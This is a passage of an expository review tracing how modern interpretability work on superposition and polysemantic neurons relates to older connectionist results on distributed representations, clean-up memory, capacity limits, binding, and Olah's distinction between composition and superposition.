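Clean-up is closer to Liu and colleagues' decoder than to a plain ReLU. Plate's clean-up memory returns the best match in the codebook and their decoder returns the k best, so both rely on knowing how many items to return. A ReLU layer tests each feature separately. Clarkson and colleagues note that a network can also perform clean-up as a set of parallel membership tests, which is what the ReLU layer computes. Either way, reading out all M items takes N weights per item. With 10,000 items and 550 dimensions, that is 5.5 million weights, which a comparison of dimensions leaves out.

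A Hopfield network feeds its output back and settles over many steps, which can correct errors or multiply them, whereas a toy model applies its ReLU only once. Sparse optimization is closer to settling than to this single step because it usually refines its answer repeatedly for each input. However, it searches for a combination of items, while a Hopfield network normally settles on one pattern. A deep network can spread the correction over several layers.

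### Learned codes and unknown dictionaries

The older capacity results mostly concern how many items fit when all items matter equally and a designer supplies the patterns. A toy model learns its directions in training and may drop some features to represent others more accurately. Elhage and colleagues note that this also distinguishes toy models from compressed sensing, where every entry of the input matters. The older results have no clear counterpart to the question of when sharing dimensions lowers a network's loss.

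Early networks learned distributed representations. For example, Hinton and colleagues trained the network that mapped spellings to meanings, and O'Reilly and Busby's network learned its own conjunctive units. But the exact capacity formulas were derived for random or designed codes, and learned codes may not follow them.

The difference between a known codebook and an unknown dictionary is more serious for anyone who wants to understand a trained network. Plate could test whether *Mark* was in a vector because he had the pattern for *Mark*, but a researcher studying a language model starts without any such patterns. Even with a formula for the number of readable items, the researcher may not be able to find the directions that represent them. Finding them is a sparse coding problem, of the kind neuroscientists studied in the 1990s to find the components of natural images. Elhage and colleagues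 observe that interpretability research reverses the role of neurons. Neuroscientists treated neurons as the sparse components of an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat neurons as the data and look for sparse components of their activity.

The two traditions also differ over which items should overlap. Hinton and colleagues wanted the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas to overlap so that learning about one would carry over to the other. In the toy models, features interfere only when they occur together, so overlap causes the least interference between features that rarely co-occur. Chimpanzees and gorillas often appear in the same text, so the two considerations can conflict. Associated items can overlap in the brain. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount that a neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

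Elhage and colleagues say that their emphasis on how likely features are to occur together distinguishes their work from the neuroscience literature they had encountered. This distinction holds for most work on tuning curves, which assumes one stimulus at a time, but not for Rosenfeld and Touretzky, whose formulas depend on k, or for Hinton, who limited the size of receptive fields by the distance between points present together. The older theory mostly lacked an account of how particular correlations should shape the code, and the blurring of similar triples in DCPS showed the need for one.

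Willshaw's and Hopfield's capacities measure how many patterns connections can store, so they do not limit how many features an activity vector can hold. In a separate line of modern work that is closer to these memories, Cheung and colleagues asked whether one set of weights can hold several independent models, which they hoped would reduce forgetting. Elhage and colleagues call this "model level" superposition and suggest it could be a special case of the superposition they study, one in which large groups of features always occur together.

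### How closely the results match

| Early result | Modern counterpart | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially many nearly orthogonal random patterns | Nearly orthogonal feature directions | Same mathematics |
| Reading items from a sum of random patterns | ReLU readout of random on/off features | Same calculation when the directions are random |
| Ghosts in a symbol memory | False readings of absent features | Similar growth with k, but no negative overlap or graded values |
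| Square law for cover-free codes | Square law for a fixed linear readout | Nearly the same rate, with different composites and proofs |
| Willshaw's threshold | ReLU with a negative bias | Close for on/off features |
| Plate's clean-up memory | Decoder that keeps the k largest readouts | Close, if the directions are known |
| Coarse coding of positions | Units shared by rarely active features | Loose, because neighbouring positions are similar and features need not be |
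| Hopfield's limit on stored patterns | Several models in one set of weights | Loose, and unrelated to the number of active features |
| Tensor products and circular convolution | Binding IDs in language models | Same problem, different mechanism |
| Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Polysemantic neurons | Similar single neurons, but expansion instead of compression |
| No clear counterpart | Training decides which features share dimensions | New question |

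The toy models do not include binding. Elhage and colleagues say that the models treat a red triangle and a blue square as four features occurring together, without recording which colour goes with which shape. Smolensky and Plate designed their schemes to record such pairings, so the older theory covers more in this respect.

### Composition and superposition

Chris Olah argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), that the term "distributed representation" covers two ideas, composition and superposition. He borrows an example from Simon Thorpe (1989), in which a network represents four shapes in four colours. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs only eight. Olah calls this composition because the network represents an object by combining independent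 features. A third code, which he calls maximal superposition, gives each coloured shape a different binary pattern over four neurons.

Composition supports generalization, because anything the network learns about red applies to every red shape. The binary code uses the fewest neurons, but it cannot represent two objects at once, and a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes from it. The local code uses the most neurons but lets a linear readout select any set of coloured shapes. Thorpe also described an intermediate code, in which the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another.

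Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of activity. If any combination of features can occur, N on/off neurons can represent only N features, because N features have 2ᴺ combinations, which take up every available pattern. If only one item is ever present, the same neurons can represent 2ᴺ items. When features are sparse, most combinations never occur, so the network can use their patterns for other features.

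A count for 1,000 on/off neurons shows how steep this trade-off is. The limits hold for any code and decoder.

| Items present at once | Largest possible number of items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | about 6 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | about 39,000 |
| Any number | 1,000 |

Olah asked readers for earlier examples of the distinction and did not claim it was new. Földiák came close to drawing it in 2002 when he compared how many items local, sparse and dense codes can represent at once. Olah's contribution is to separate this limit from generalization. Accounts of distributed representation often say that it generalizes well and can represent more items than it has units, but Olah points out that a code gains one of these advantages partly by losing some of the other.

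### Acknowledged influence

Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition in artificial networks to a 2018 paper by Arora and others. Arora's group proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose vector has main components close to words for clothing and for competition results. Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. Meanwhile, researchers who examined individual units kept finding polysemantic neurons, which superposition could explain.

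This line of descent includes word vectors, sparse coding and compressed sensing, but not Willshaw's network or the symbol memories. Templeton and colleagues give a similar history and suggest that superposition is arguably just compressed sensing and the mathematics of frames, applied seriously to neural networks. Frames, which mathematicians introduced in 1952, are sets of vectors that can outnumber the dimensions of their space. The limit on how far apart M directions can be in N dimensions comes from this kind of mathematics and was known by 1974.

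Elhage and colleagues also discuss distributed representations in neuroscience, using Thorpe's example of coloured shapes, but present this as a related field rather than the source of their model. After publication, readers told them about further connections, which they listed with a warning that they did not know the work well enough to review it in detail. Templeton and colleagues later referred readers to the same related-work section for vector-symbolic architectures. These architectures, which include Plate's, therefore seem to have entered the discussion after the toy models were finished.

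Templeton and colleagues call superposition "a subtype of distributed representation". This is nearly right, since some distributed representations, such as the rotated directions in the earlier example, don't involve superposition. But two features that share a single unit with opposite signs are in superposition, even though the code is hardly distributed by Hinton's definition.

Some of the researchers who developed the modern methods knew at least part of the older work on memory. Trenton Bricken, who showed with Pehlevan in 2021 that attention approximates Kanerva's memory, co-wrote Templeton and colleagues' paper, and Olah thanks him in his note. This does not show that the toy models came from the older work, and Bricken did not co-write the paper on them.

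Recent papers cite the older literature for different purposes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite Thorpe and Plate for the general idea that the brain represents concepts by combinations of neurons, then take their mathematics from frames and compressed sensing. Shi and colleagues cite the 2013 experiment by Rigotti and colleagues mainly to distinguish mixed selectivity from superposition. They also cite Orhan and Ma (2015), who found that some kinds of mixing impair the recovery of separate stimuli more than halving the neurons' gain would. Mixing can thus help a readout classify combinations of stimuli but make the individual stimuli harder to recover.

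*Relational Composition* (2024) draws more directly on the older ideas about binding. It warns that researchers who search for meaningful directions may miss information about relations. For instance, a binding ID can link two items without meaning anything by itself, so a researcher who found its direction might be unable to interpret it. The paper suggests that earlier schemes for representing structures as vectors could help researchers recognize such mechanisms in trained networks.
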